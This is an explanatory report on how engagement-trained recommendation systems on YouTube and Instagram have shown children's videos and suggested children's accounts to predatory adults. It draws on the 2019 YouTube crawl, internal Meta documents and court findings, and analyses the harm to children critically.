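# How engagement-driven recommendation systems have connected children with predatory adults

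## How a system trained on engagement chooses an audience for a child's video

A recommendation system is software that chooses and orders the videos, posts or accounts a person sees without having searched for them. It fills the sidebar on YouTube, the Explore page on Instagram and the For You page on TikTok. Companies train most of these systems to predict engagement, which means actions such as watching, liking, commenting, following and returning to the platform. The specific quantity a company trains its system to increase is called the engagement objective.

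Adults with a sexual interest in children also watch, like, comment and follow. Since the late 2010s, reporters, academic researchers and government lawyers have documented cases of recommendation systems on YouTube, Instagram, Facebook and other platforms showing children's videos and accounts to these adults. The term "predatory audience" covers adults who seek out children's content or accounts for sexual purposes, whether they only watch or also make contact. Contact can turn into grooming, in which an adult builds a child's trust to abuse them sexually, or into sextortion, in which someone threatens to expose a person's sexual images to get money, more images or sexual acts. Some of the cases involve child sexual abuse material (CSAM), sexually explicit imagery of a minor, which is illegal to make, share or possess. CSAM made by the minor it shows, sometimes under coercion, is called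 self-generated CSAM. But much of what a predatory audience watches is ordinary, such as a home video a family posted for friends.

A recommendation system can match a child's video with predatory adults without anyone at the platform intending it. Companies have publicly described the steps that can lead to this. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that these steps are simple to understand, even though companies keep many of the details secret.

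### From billions of posts to one screen

Engineers at Meta (2023), which owns Instagram, describe how Instagram's Explore page selects what to show. Explore draws on billions of items, too many for any computer to score before the page loads. The software therefore first gathers a few thousand candidates using methods that need little computation, then applies more intensive methods to fewer of them.

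One method that needs little computation uses two neural networks, one for users and one for items. Each network turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position on a map. Training shifts the positions until users lie close to the items they engage with, and the system then gathers candidates by looking up the items nearest to the user. Another method starts from the posts a user has liked, saved or shared and fetches the items nearest to each one.

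The system identifies users as neighbours mostly by their behaviour. Two users are similar if they have engaged with a similar set of posts, and two posts are similar if a similar set of users has engaged with them. Age, sex and location help when a person has just joined, but the behavioural record soon matters much more. Narayanan calculated in his Knight First Amendment Institute essay that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, and skips half of what they see, leaves a record of more than half a million videos.

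The resulting groups have no names. Some years ago Netflix customers complained that the company seemed to choose film thumbnails according to their race, and Netflix replied that it did not ask for anyone's race. Narayanan pointed out that both could be right, because viewing history alone was enough to reconstruct something close to racial categories. In the same way, a system can group adults who watch children's videos for sexual reasons, even if no field, label or rule in its code refers to them. *Recommended Selves* (2026) calls such systems actuarial. As in insurance, the software treats each person according to what people with similar records have done.

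Newer methods distinguish a person's separate interests more sharply. TikTok's *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026) explains that a single point on the map represents someone with several interests poorly, because it tends to fall somewhere between them. TikTok's model instead generates several points from the user's history and gathers candidates around each. A man who mostly watches football and sometimes watches other people's children would presumably get candidates for both. The report measures the method's success by engagement, which it says rose 4.1 per cent within the type of content where TikTok deployed the method and 0.01 per cent across the app.

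After Instagram's Explore page gathers thousands of candidate posts, a lightweight model narrows them down. A heavier model takes the best hundred and estimates the probability that the user will click on each one, like it, ask to see less like it, and so on. The software combines these estimates into one score, sorts the posts by score, and applies some final rules, such as not showing the same author twice in a row. Whatever the user does next, even scrolling past, gives Meta new data, which it can use to retrain the models every hour.

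### The ranking formula

The usual score is a weighted sum:

score(u, i) = w₁ × P₁(u, i) + w₂ × P₂(u, i) + … + wₙ × Pₙ(u, i)

Here u is the user who has opened the app and i is an item the system might show. P₁(u, i) through Pₙ(u, i) are the model's estimated probabilities that the user will take each of n different actions, such as a like, on seeing the item. Each w is a weight that sets how much the matching action counts, and it is negative for actions that signal dislike.

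Twitter, now X, published part of its code in 2023. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) gives weights from that release of 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. Suppose a user has a 2 per cent chance of replying to a post, a 4 per cent chance of retweeting it and a 10 per cent chance of liking it. Multiplying each chance by its weight and adding the results gives 0.27 + 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.36, and three quarters of that comes from the reply, the least likely action. The weights, which people choose, therefore matter a great deal. Facebook once counted a reshare thirty times as heavily as a like, then cut the figure to 1.5 in 2020 after staff noticed how much harmful material was going viral.

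YouTube's main quantity is expected watch time, which is also a weighted sum. It is the sum of each possible number of seconds watched multiplied by its probability, with an ignored recommendation counting as zero seconds. In practice, it can be calculated as the chance of a click multiplied by the average time watched after a click.

No large platform ranks by this core alone. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, reported that a full ranking formula often has hundreds of further terms, including scores for spam, nudity or toxicity. Those terms can demote a bad item, but they may not help when nothing is wrong with the item itself.

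### A swimming video and its five hundred viewers

In an invented example, a family posts a four-minute video of a day at the pool. The platform could show it to 100,000 ordinary viewers and to 500 others who have watched many videos of children they do not know. Ordinary viewers rarely click on it, and only one in twenty of those who do watches to the end. Most of the 500 click, and nine in ten of those watch to the end. The video competes with a cooking clip for a single place on each viewer's screen. In both groups, 5 per cent of viewers click on the cooking clip, and they watch it for two minutes on average.

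| | Ordinary viewers | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 100,000 | 500 |
| Chance of a click on the swimming video | 2% | 60% |
| Average time watched after a click | 30 seconds | 220 seconds |
| Expected watch time, swimming video | 0.6 seconds | 132 seconds |
| Expected watch time, cooking clip | 6 seconds | 6 seconds |

If the system had to show everyone the same video, it would choose the cooking clip, which would get 603,000 seconds of viewing across all 100,500 people, against 126,000 for the family's swimming video. The swimming video would then get only the few views it was meant for. But the system ranks videos separately for each person, so it shows the cooking clip to the 100,000 and the swimming video to the 500. Total viewing rises to 666,000 seconds, 10 per cent more than the cooking clip gets alone. This is the best possible arrangement by the only measure the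 system has, and it means that every stranger who sees the family's video belongs to the group of 500.

The ranking for each person in that group would be the same whether the group had fifty people or five, because it depends only on whether 132 is more than 6.

The system also doesn't need to know about the group beforehand. If it tries the new video on 1,000 people at random, about five will come from the small group. Those five should produce about 660 seconds of watching, while the other 995 produce about 597 seconds in total. The system then looks for people whose histories resemble those of the viewers who stayed, and the 500 people in the group have similar histories. If they also comment and follow, a formula that includes those actions strengthens the result. A family or child who sees the view count jump may well post another video like it.

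The system does not record why someone watches a video. If a grandmother and a man watching for sexual reasons both finish a 240-second video, it records 240 seconds for each. Their wider histories differ, because she watches videos of one family and he watches videos of hundreds, but the system uses that difference only to predict that he will watch the next child too. Narayanan makes the general point in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that these algorithms find patterns in behaviour but have no common sense with which to interpret them.

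Real predictions are much rougher than the numbers in the table. On most platforms users engage with fewer than 1 per cent of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5 per cent, so a 60 per cent chance of a click is generous. Narayanan says the systems predict individual behaviour poorly but are accurate in the aggregate, and are good at finding the few people who are receptive to something obscure. His example is restaurant videos from Princeton, a town too small to support its own food account. The same ability can find an audience for a child's video, though most people who benefit from it would be sorry to lose it.

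Platforms choose how strongly to use that ability when they design a feed. *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* (Edelson, 2025) calls this setting specificity, meaning how far a feed aims at each person's narrow interests rather than at what a broad audience will accept. A feed set for a broad audience would show the 500 the cooking clip.

### Suggesting a person instead of a video

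So far the system has placed a video in a feed, which is a content recommendation. Platforms also make account suggestions, which propose people or accounts to befriend or follow. A separate algorithm usually makes these, with its own data and its own target, although both kinds of recommendation can appear on the same screen. X's home timeline, for example, mixes account suggestions with posts.

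A content recommendation brings a child's video more viewers, while an account suggestion introduces the child to someone, often an unconnected adult, meaning an adult account that the minor's account has not accepted as a friend or follower. The platform may suggest the child's account to the adult or the adult's account to the child. In the *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, a judge found that Meta's systems match children and predators in both directions when they predict engagement. If the suggested account is parent-run, meaning that it features a child but a parent or other adult manages it, the suggestion connects the follower with that adult, who decides what to post and which followers to accept.

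Separate algorithms recommend videos and accounts, so fixing one does not fix the other. A company can stop recommending children's videos to a certain adult and still recommend the children's accounts to him.

### When the proxy and the outcome part

Companies that run recommendation systems want revenue and satisfied users who come back, but they cannot trace those outcomes to the choice of a single video. They can measure engagement, such as watch time, after every video, so they use it as a proxy for the outcomes that are harder to measure. Some changes raise engagement but leave those outcomes the same or make them worse. An optimiser will make such a change whenever it finds one, because it is set up only to increase engagement.

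Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, showed that this can happen even on a platform whose only goal is its users' happiness. They compare the platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of crisps when the guest who emptied it was hoping somebody would take it away. In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If the current item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next item. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. A session can grow longer because the reflective self is getting more out of it, or because the impulsive self is making more of the decisions. The platform records a longer session in both cases, but in the second the user is worse off.

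*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) offers some evidence of this gap. Young adults arranged news feeds according to what they said they wanted, and the results resembled an engagement-maximising feed less than randomly ordered feeds did. But what people say they want and what keeps them engaged do not always conflict. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a comparison group. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) reports that re-ranking feeds for prosocial aims reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Reddit but increased it on X.

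All of that work concerns the welfare of the person watching, not the child in the swimming video. A member of the 500 may want to watch the video without any inner conflict and be glad afterwards that he did. In that case the proxy matches his interests perfectly, but the harm falls on the child, whose experience it does not measure.

This is why asking users what they think, the most common remedy for bad proxies, does little here. Meta announced in *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) that it had added survey answers to likes and watch time in its ranking of short videos. According to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026), the survey asked, "How well does this video match your interests?" A predatory viewer could truthfully give a child's video the top mark. The "Not Interested" option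 that Meta describes in *Instagram Explore AI system* has the same limit, because it helps only when the viewer wants to see less.

Platforms' experiments can also miss effects on the people who post. A company normally tests a change by giving it to a random set of users and comparing their activity with everyone else's. Cunningham and colleagues note that the long experiments comparing ranked with chronological feeds measured effects only on viewers, not on the people who made the posts. In the swimming example, such a test could record a 10 per cent rise in watch time as a success without measuring any effect on the family.

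### Where a constraint can act

A company, legislator or court can intervene at several points to prevent the match. One is the system's training objective, which could be something other than engagement or could combine engagement with a measure of safety. Narayanan testified in the New Mexico case that Meta's developers set the goals of its algorithms and could set others. Another is the score, from which a ranking penalty subtracts an amount for estimated risk, though high predicted engagement can still outweigh the penalty. In the swimming example, a penalty worth 50 seconds leaves the video at 82, still above the cooking clip at 6, and only a penalty above 126 changes the order. A recommendation ban removes certain items, or certain pairings of user and item, from the set of candidates before ranking, whatever engagement the model predicts. Default settings, such as whether a teenager's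 account starts out private, also matter because few people change them. In an internal analysis, Meta found that 0.72 per cent of people hid like counts when they had to choose to, while 35 per cent left them hidden when that was the default. Lastly, a company can remove a feature altogether, such as comments on children's videos or account suggestions for minors, so that safety no longer depends on the system's predictions about it.

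Platforms already filter candidates heavily, but mostly by examining the item. X's code contains filters for gore, adult content, spam and violence, and Instagram removes sexual or frequently reported posts from a user's history before it searches for similar ones. A family's swimming video should pass all of these filters because the video itself is harmless, and the danger comes from showing it to certain viewers. A ban on recommending such videos therefore has to cover all videos of children, including those that grandmothers enjoy, or depend on who is watching. To identify risky viewers, a company needs a suspicious-adult classifier, a model that estimates from behaviour whether an adult account poses a risk to minors. Such a model will flag some harmless adults and miss some dangerous ones.

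### What crawls, test accounts, documents and witnesses can show

Outsiders cannot watch the ranking happen, so what they know about these systems comes from several sorts of evidence, each with its own gaps.

In 2019, researchers crawled YouTube with a program that collected the recommendations attached to one video, then those attached to the recommended videos, and so on. A crawl can cover many items and show which ones the system links, but not who followed the links or why. Results also depend on whether the crawler has a viewing history. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), an audit of YouTube's political news recommendations, therefore records a first round of recommendations with no history, then four more rounds, each following a watched video. This separates what YouTube recommends to everyone from what it recommends based on earlier viewing.

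Researchers, reporters and investigators create test accounts to record what a platform recommends. They can, for example, give an account an adult's age and have it follow a certain kind of account. The results are good evidence of how the platform responds to particular behaviour, but poor evidence of how often real users get the same response, because the testers chose the behaviour, sometimes to provoke a result. Platforms also run different settings for different groups of users at the same time, so two careful tests can accurately record different results.

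Internal company documents can supply numbers that outsiders lack, because staff can count actual users and contacts. They can also show what a company knew and when. In a June 2023 presentation that a judge of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court cites, Meta staff wrote that "teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms." In *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (2021), Meta had told the public that its primary objective for Facebook's feed was long-term value. The two statements may concern different products and don't strictly contradict each other, but without the presentation outsiders would have only the public one. But outsiders see only the internal documents that a whistleblower copied or a litigant obtained, often without the reply a colleague sent the next day. The record can also end abruptly. Narayanan could follow Facebook's weights little further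 than the first half of 2020, because the leaked files become sparse after that.

Witnesses can explain what a document meant or how a system worked, and the other side can cross-examine them. In New Mexico, Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company's product was "very good at connecting people with interests", including an interest in little girls. This is his informed judgement rather than a measurement. Expert witnesses generally appear for one side, and even a detailed complaint consists of allegations. A finding by a judge or jury that has heard both sides carries more weight, but it still rests on what the parties presented to that one court.

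Source code would seem to show why a system chooses a particular audience, but people outside the companies rarely have it. X is the exception because it has published code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) notes that outside tests can show how a system behaves but not why, and examines whether the published code can explain it. Bekavac and Mayer could trace a post from a pool of about 1,700 candidates to the finished timeline, but at 13 points the process depended on material that was not in the published code. The model that predicts the 15 kinds of engagement was missing, and the ranking weights were all set to zero because X keeps the real values elsewhere.

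## YouTube's recommendation of children's home videos, 2019

In February 2019 a video blogger published a series of videos about the comments strangers were leaving on YouTube videos of children. Two US senators summarised his findings that June in a letter included in *Senate Hearing 116-572*. They wrote that predators were using the comments to find one another, swap contact details and link to CSAM.

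The Guardian reported on similar comments on 21 February, and the Independent Inquiry into Child Sexual Abuse (IICSA), a public inquiry in England and Wales, later questioned YouTube's owner, Google, about the article. According to IICSA's *The Internet Investigation Report*, the videos contained no CSAM. They showed girls playing, exercising and doing gymnastics. Some commenters made sexual remarks about the girls, and others pointed viewers to particular moments. The Guardian also found that once a new account had watched a few of these videos, the Watch Next feature kept recommending more of them, with similar comments underneath. The Guardian used only one test account, but it reported the problem more than three months before the better-known report in The New York Times.

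Disney and the maker of Fortnite were among the advertisers that quickly pulled their advertisements. Google reviewed the videos in the Guardian's article and closed 360 accounts, in large part for violations related to CSAM. Then, on 28 February, YouTube announced that it would switch off comments on videos showing minors. The company called comments "a core part of the YouTube experience" but considered the change critical for young people's safety (Newcomb, 2019, *YouTube Hopes to Silence Child Predators by Shuttering Comments*). The work would take several months, and a small number of channels would keep their comments, according to DW's *YouTube blocks comments on videos with kids*. By June, YouTube had disabled comments on tens of millions of videos.

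Google already had a model for detecting abusive comments. Its witness at the inquiry, Kristie Canegallo, said the company turned comments off because the model was "not working as well as we wanted it to". She accepted that Google had probably lost money when advertisers left, but said no single article had prompted its child-safety work, which had continued throughout 2018.

Creators also had money at stake. Tubefilter's *YouTube Disables Comments On Tens Of Millions Of Videos Featuring Kids* (2019) describes a creator's complaint about an earlier YouTube policy, under which a video could lose its advertisements because of inappropriate comments, even if the video itself was suitable for advertising. She thought it unfair to punish creators for what other people wrote.

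Switching off comments under children's videos stopped predatory viewers from meeting there. It also removed the clearest public sign that they were watching, while YouTube could still recommend more videos of children to them.

### A map of Brazilian YouTube

Jonas Kaiser, Yasodora Córdova and Adrian Rauchfleisch set out to map the main communities on YouTube in Brazil, where voters had recently elected YouTubers to office. They were not looking for children's videos. Kaiser and Córdova worked at the Berkman Klein Center, an internet research centre at Harvard University, and Rauchfleisch at National Taiwan University. *The implications of venturing down the rabbit hole* (Kaiser and Rauchfleisch, 2019) describes how the project changed direction.

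The team began with 451 channels: political channels, conspiracy-theory channels and the top 250 from a site that ranks channels. They added every channel that the owners of those 451 promoted on their own pages, which gave them 1,851 starting points. They then collected the channels that YouTube's "related channels" feature suggested for each starting point, then the channels suggested for those, and so on for five rounds. This produced a network of 12,341 channels.

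Software then divided the network into communities by which channels YouTube linked together. The researchers examined about 3,000 channels in the largest communities and were surprised to find a group of sexually suggestive channels. About 50 channels, or 0.4 per cent of the network, made up most of the trail of recommendations to the children's videos.

In the second stage they switched from channels to videos. They took the suggestive channels' most-viewed videos since January 2018 and collected the top 20 recommendations for each. They then grouped the recommended videos by channel and looked for communities again. One community showed adults in suggestive but not explicit situations. A second was harder to characterise and included channels that seemed to belong to teenagers. The third consisted mostly of channels with videos of small children. Some of these channels seemed to belong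 to a parent or to the child, while others had apparently uploaded videos of several children.

The researchers opened only a few of the children's videos. Most had three or four views, about what a family might expect from a home video. One had more than 250,000 views, and the difference they noticed was that the child in it was wearing less. They thought most or all of the videos they saw were legal in the United States, though some certainly broke YouTube's own rules.

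The team took their data to The New York Times instead of writing an academic paper. Max Fisher and Amanda Taub published the story on 3 June 2019 as *On YouTube's Digital Playground, an Open Gate for Pedophiles*. The reporters added the case of a Brazilian family whose video of children playing in a pool had reached 400,000 views.

### What the map can support

The crawl showed that YouTube's software linked these videos to one another and to sexual videos of adults. The conclusion that YouTube was finding a predatory audience for the children's videos depends on several further inferences, some better supported than others.

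The videos may have been linked because the same people watched them. Nobody outside YouTube could see the viewing records, but Mediaite's *NY Times Report Finds Youtube’s Algorithm May Have Driven Users to Videos* mentions children in Latin America and Eastern Europe, whose families presumably did not know one another or share a language. A shared audience would be a good explanation for the links between their videos, though similar titles or images might also explain some of them.

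The argument also depends on the shared audience being predatory. Children enjoy watching other children, so an audience of ten-year-olds could explain the links between swimming videos, but it is much harder to see why ten-year-olds would link those videos to sexual videos of adults. The comments from February and the gap between four views and 250,000 also suggest a predatory audience, although the researchers compared only a handful of videos.

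Recommendations probably account for much of the 250,000 and the 400,000 views, because YouTube said that they drove 70 per cent of all views on the site. But that figure is an average for the whole site, and the share for one video could be very different. Some of the views could have come from links that people shared on other sites.

Kaiser and Rauchfleisch measured how many recommendations a person would have to follow from each channel in the network to reach the community of sexually suggestive channels. More than half of the channels eventually led there, but most were more than ten steps away. The children's videos could be even further away, since the measurement stopped at the sexually suggestive channels.

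Ten steps is a long way for a viewer with no particular destination. In an invented example with only one route and five channels offered on each page, a viewer choosing at random would have about a one in ten million chance of making the right choice ten times in a row. The true figure would be different, because real networks have many routes and people do not click at random. Still, the map gives little reason to think that ordinary viewers of football or politics often ended up at videos of children.

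A viewer with a sexual interest in children could reach children's videos in far fewer clicks. He could start from the suggestive channels, or from a child's video he had found by searching, and would choose the recommendations that interested him. From one child's video, the next was a single click away.

The Times, as summarised in The Week's *YouTube's algorithm reportedly led users from sexual content to videos*, reported that recommendations that began with sexual videos of adults placed more and more emphasis on youth, until YouTube suddenly began to recommend videos of young children. YouTube denied that its recommendations had this "rabbit hole" effect.

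The disagreement is partly about what a crawl measures. Gizmodo Australia explained that a server had followed YouTube's recommendations thousands of times and mapped where they led. The Week wrote that YouTube had recommended the children's videos to users who had previously watched sexual content, and ITIF (2019), a technology policy think tank, wrote that YouTube had recommended them to people who seemed to have sexual motives. The crawl did not observe such users, though they may well have existed.

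"The algorithm doesn't force you to click on anything," Kaiser said in the Berkman Klein Center's *How YouTube was recommending kids’ videos to pedophiles* (2019), but he added that it makes going down the rabbit hole easier.

Later research on hateful videos suggests how both sides could be partly right. Popular Science's *YouTube’s extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow* reported on a study of such videos after YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019. Most users did not see them, but YouTube could strengthen the echo chambers of those who did. If children's videos followed the same pattern, YouTube could truthfully say that its system did not lead the typical user to them. Even so, a tiny fraction of YouTube's two billion monthly users would be enough to produce the 400,000 views in the Brazilian family's case.

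### Changes before and after the story

After the Times reporters contacted YouTube, but before their story was published, the company removed several of the videos and left many others up, according to Android Authority's *YouTube tries to brush away criticisms of pedophilic content promotion* (2019). Fisher wrote on Twitter that YouTube's system had also stopped linking the children's videos together immediately after the Times notified the company. YouTube told him the timing was a coincidence. When he pressed, it said the change might have been related to the Times's notice but would not confirm that it was.

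While the Times was waiting for YouTube's comments, YouTube also withdrew the related-channels feature that the crawl depended on. The company said people did not use the feature often. Kaiser and Rauchfleisch found the timing "telling" and said YouTube had never contacted them about their research. None of this proves why YouTube acted. But if it broke the links deliberately, it could evidently do so within days and without removing the videos.

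YouTube responded publicly on the day of the story in *An update on our efforts to protect minors and families* (2019). It barred younger minors from livestreaming unless an adult was clearly with them, and said channels that ignored the rule could lose the ability to stream. It also said it had improved its model for identifying videos that may put minors at risk and had limited recommendations of videos "featuring minors in risky situations". By its account, the limits already applied to tens of millions of videos.

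YouTube also wrote that it had removed more than 800,000 videos for child-safety violations in the first three months of 2019, most of them before they had ten views. That figure has little bearing on the home videos, because most of them broke no rule. YouTube itself said that the vast majority of videos featuring minors, including those in the news reports, were "innocently posted".

Limiting recommendations was the measure that addressed how the system matched children's videos with predatory viewers, but YouTube said the least about it. When Tubefilter (2019) asked what the limit involved, the company declined to elaborate. It could have meant a ban on recommending the videos or only a ranking penalty, which engagement from predatory viewers might outweigh.

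Every measure in the June announcement also depended on judging the video, the comment or the livestream rather than the viewer. Three days later, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn wrote to YouTube's chief executive to ask whether the company did anything to stop its system from recommending videos of minors on the basis of "patterns from predatory users". They also asked how YouTube would decide that a video put a child at risk, which is hard to judge from the video alone.

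### Why YouTube kept recommending videos of children

The senators asked whether YouTube would take the simpler step of not recommending any videos of children until it had fixed the problem. Senator Amy Klobuchar asked Google why it had refused to do this, given reports that it could identify such videos automatically.

In its written answer, Google did not dispute that it could identify videos featuring minors, which it had already done to disable comments on tens of millions of them. It wrote that many of these videos, such as mainstream productions with child actors and families' video diaries, are of no interest to "bad actors". A complete ban on recommending videos with children would prevent their creators from finding audiences and building businesses, it argued. Google thought this unnecessary because it could adjust recommendations for the videos of concern.

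The change would have hurt those creators. A family channel that got the average 70 per cent of its views from recommendations would have lost those views unless its audience found it some other way. But the argument applies only to people who want strangers to watch. A family that posted a pool video for relatives would have lost only views it hadn't sought, since the relatives could still open the link.

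A few months earlier, YouTube had disabled comments on harmless videos as well as risky ones because its model could not reliably identify bad comments. It did so despite acknowledging creators' complaint that this removed a valuable way to connect with their audiences. For recommendations, however, YouTube relied on a model to identify risky videos. Google may have had good evidence that this model worked better than the one for comments, but it gave none in its answer to Klobuchar.

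Senator Josh Hawley told a Senate hearing in July that YouTube had refused to stop recommending the videos because it would lose advertising revenue, according to his office's *Senator Hawley Calls Out YouTube for Refusing to Stop Recommending Videos* (2019). His explanation is compatible with Google's, because YouTube shares advertising revenue with many creators and both lose money when the creators' traffic falls.

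Hawley had introduced a bill on 20 June that would have imposed the ban by law, prohibiting video sites from recommending videos that they knew, or should have known, featured minors. *Sen. Hawley Announces Legislation Forcing YouTube to Stop Catering to Pedophiles*, published by his office, summarizes the bill as covering only videos that primarily feature minors and exempting professional productions such as television talent shows. The videos could still have appeared in search results, so predators could have looked for them there. ITIF, which considered the child safety concerns justified but the bill misguided, gives the maximum penalties as $10,000 a day or five years in prison.

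The bill's exemption for professional productions would have covered some of the creators Google mentioned, but YouTube would have had to stop recommending family video diaries, which fall between a television show and a home video. The bill had no co-sponsors and died in committee, according to LegiScan's *Protecting Children from Online Predators Act of 2019* (2019). Brazil, where the crawl began, passed a law on children online in 2025.

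### Measuring the narrower limits

The best test of YouTube's position would be a count of how often it recommended risky videos of children before and after June 2019, and to whom. Google gave the Senate a much broader figure that month, saying that views from recommendations of "borderline" content and harmful misinformation had fallen by more than 50 per cent in the United States.

Blumenthal asked Google's witness, Maggie Stanphill, what specific steps the company had taken to stop promoting content that sexualised children. She replied that YouTube now classified such content as borderline. Blackburn called the response inadequate. Stanphill's answer meant that children's videos were in the same category as conspiracy theories and other misinformation, which YouTube had begun limiting recommendations of in January. The combined figure would look much the same whether recommendations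 of risky children's videos had fallen by nearly 100 per cent or hardly at all.

In a written question, Blumenthal asked why the drop was only 50 per cent when YouTube controlled the recommendations and could reduce them to zero. Google answered that it was expanding the new effort carefully, to avoid catching material that its systems had trouble telling apart from borderline content. It added that borderline content and harmful misinformation made up less than 1 per cent of viewing on YouTube. Google said elsewhere in its answers that users watched more than a billion hours a day, so 1 per cent would be more than ten million hours a day.

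Outsiders could not easily check the findings. Kaiser and Rauchfleisch normally encourage replication, but here they "explicitly wanted to avoid it at any cost", because publishing their method would have shown people how to find the videos. They described it in detail only after YouTube had withdrawn the related-channels feature, which made the work impossible to reproduce. They thought it irresponsible to leave the children exposed for the year or more that academic publication would take. Before going to the Times, they consulted lawyers at Harvard and at the newspaper, because a crawl of this kind can collect illegal material by accident. They reported the channels to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American organisation that receives such reports.

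The withdrawal therefore closed one route to the videos, but it also prevented anyone from repeating the crawl to check whether the other routes had closed. Independent auditors with access to YouTube's records could have checked this without publishing a method, and Blumenthal and Blackburn had asked the company to commit to such an audit.

YouTube has since described further protections for minors. It says in *What are YouTube's Youth Principles?* that it ends livestreams featuring minors who are not visibly accompanied by an adult, and in a fact sheet on child safety that it sets uploads to private by default for users under 18. The private default should prevent a good deal of accidental exposure, but it depends on the account holder's age, so it would not apply when a parent uploads a video of a child's day at the pool.

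## Friend and follow suggestions that paired adults with teenagers, 2018 to 2024

An account suggestion can lead straight to a friend or follow request, whereas a stranger who watches a child's video on YouTube may never contact the child. Facebook suggests accounts through People You May Know, and Instagram does so through Accounts You May Follow. A Facebook friendship begins only when the other person accepts the request. On Instagram, anyone can follow a public account immediately, but the owner of a private account has to approve each follower.

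A crawl like the one of YouTube would reveal little about these features, because each user's suggestions depend on that user's own connections. Most of the evidence comes from internal documents that Meta had to hand over in lawsuits. Lawyers for six American school districts quoted many of them in *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief that argues only their side of the case against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube. The US District Court for the Northern District of California has since let one of the six cases go ahead in its *Social Media MDL Public Nuisance Order*. To do so, the judge had to find only that a jury could reasonably decide for the district, not to accept the district's account. In a parallel case by 29 states, the same court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) limits the claims about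 harmful design to three features, which do not include account suggestions.

### How one follow leads to the next

Account suggestions usually draw on a person's existing connections, the accounts that similar people follow, and the person's past interactions. Suppose 20 teenagers in a swimming club all follow one another on Instagram. If a man with no link to the club follows one of them, he is linked through that swimmer to the other 19. Once he follows five, he has five links to each of the remaining 15, probably more than he has to most of his colleagues' friends. If some of the five follow him back, the next swimmer may see that she and this man have friends in common, and she may take him for somebody's uncle or coach.

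A recommendation system can connect a man to children who have never met each other by comparing the accounts he follows with those other users follow. If he and another man follow the same ten children, the system treats the two men as similar and suggests to each man the children only the other follows. Each man's past interactions then affect the order of his suggestions. A man who has opened many children's profiles and followed children Instagram suggested before is more likely to follow the next one, so a system that predicts follows will rank that child near the top.

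Meta's staff tested its recommendations in June 2019. They reported that users who follow minors' accounts "will be recommended similar accounts", as well as photos of teenagers in Explore, according to findings by New Mexico's First Judicial District Court. In *Testimony* to a Senate subcommittee, the campaigner Bridgette Norring (2026) included internal documents with more on the 2019 tests. In one case, Instagram had placed a minor among the top suggestions for an account "engaged in groomer-esque behavior", and staff recorded the root cause as "The recommendation algorithms worked as intended."

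That diagnosis ruled out the easiest kind of repair, fixing a bug, because the software was already doing what its engineers meant it to do.

### What Meta counted in 2019

The New Mexico court also quoted a figure from the June 2019 document, which reported that 26 per cent of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. That figure alone can't show whether the system treated groomers differently from anyone else. It would have to be compared with the percentage of teenagers among the suggestions to ordinary adults.

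The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition and consumer protection agency, made the missing comparison public in May 2025, when it presented the report at its antitrust trial against Meta. According to Bloomberg Law's *Instagram Suggested 'Groomers' Connect With Minors, FTC Says* (2025), minors made up 27 per cent of the follow recommendations to groomers and 7 per cent of those to all adults. The share was therefore nearly four times as high for groomers as for adults overall. The gap between 26 and 27 per cent may come from counting people in one case and recommendations in the other.

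Age could account for part of the fourfold difference. "All adults" includes 18-year-olds with 17-year-old classmates, and if the groomers were unusually young, some of their suggestions would have been minors anyway. If they were older than average, the fourfold figure understates the difference, since an ordinary 45-year-old was presumably shown a smaller share of minors than the 7 per cent for all adults. A comparison with other adults of the same age would show how much age matters, but neither the court nor Bloomberg Law gives one.

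The meaning of the fourfold figure also depends on how Meta decided who was a groomer. Bloomberg Law says only that Meta had identified the accounts as showing predatory behaviour towards children. If staff identified them by their contacts with minors, those contacts would partly explain the result, because they also lead the system to suggest more minors. A youth coach who followed similar accounts might have received similar suggestions. The figure would then be weak evidence that the system favoured predators over harmless adults with the same habits, though the system would still have suggested children to predators.

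Instagram also did not know every user's age. It did not require new users to give a date of birth until December 2019, according to the school districts' brief, and in April 2020 an employee wrote that it had ages for "55ish percent of people". The analysts must have estimated many users' ages or left those accounts out, so both percentages are approximate.

Instagram recommended about 2 million minors to groomers over three months, and 22 per cent of the recommendations led to a follow request. Multiplying these figures gives the estimate in Norring's packet that roughly 440,000 children received requests from groomers. But the 22 per cent is a share of recommendations rather than of children, and Instagram could recommend one child to many groomers. If it had recommended each of the 2 million five times, and each recommendation had an independent 22 per cent chance of producing a request,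 about 1.4 million children would have received at least one. If most of the requests went to a small number of children, the number who received one could be below 440,000.

The school districts date the 2 million figure to 2023, while Norring's packet dates it to 2019. The earlier date is much more likely, because Bloomberg Law attributes the figure to a report that executives shared in June 2019. The figure therefore probably doesn't show how well the safeguards that Meta added in 2021 worked.

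### Suggestions to teenagers, and People You May Know

According to the school districts' brief, an internal Meta audit in 2022 found that Accounts You May Follow had recommended 1.4 million potential violators to teenagers in a single day. The suspected violations were "inappropriate interactions with children", Meta's term for conduct that includes grooming.

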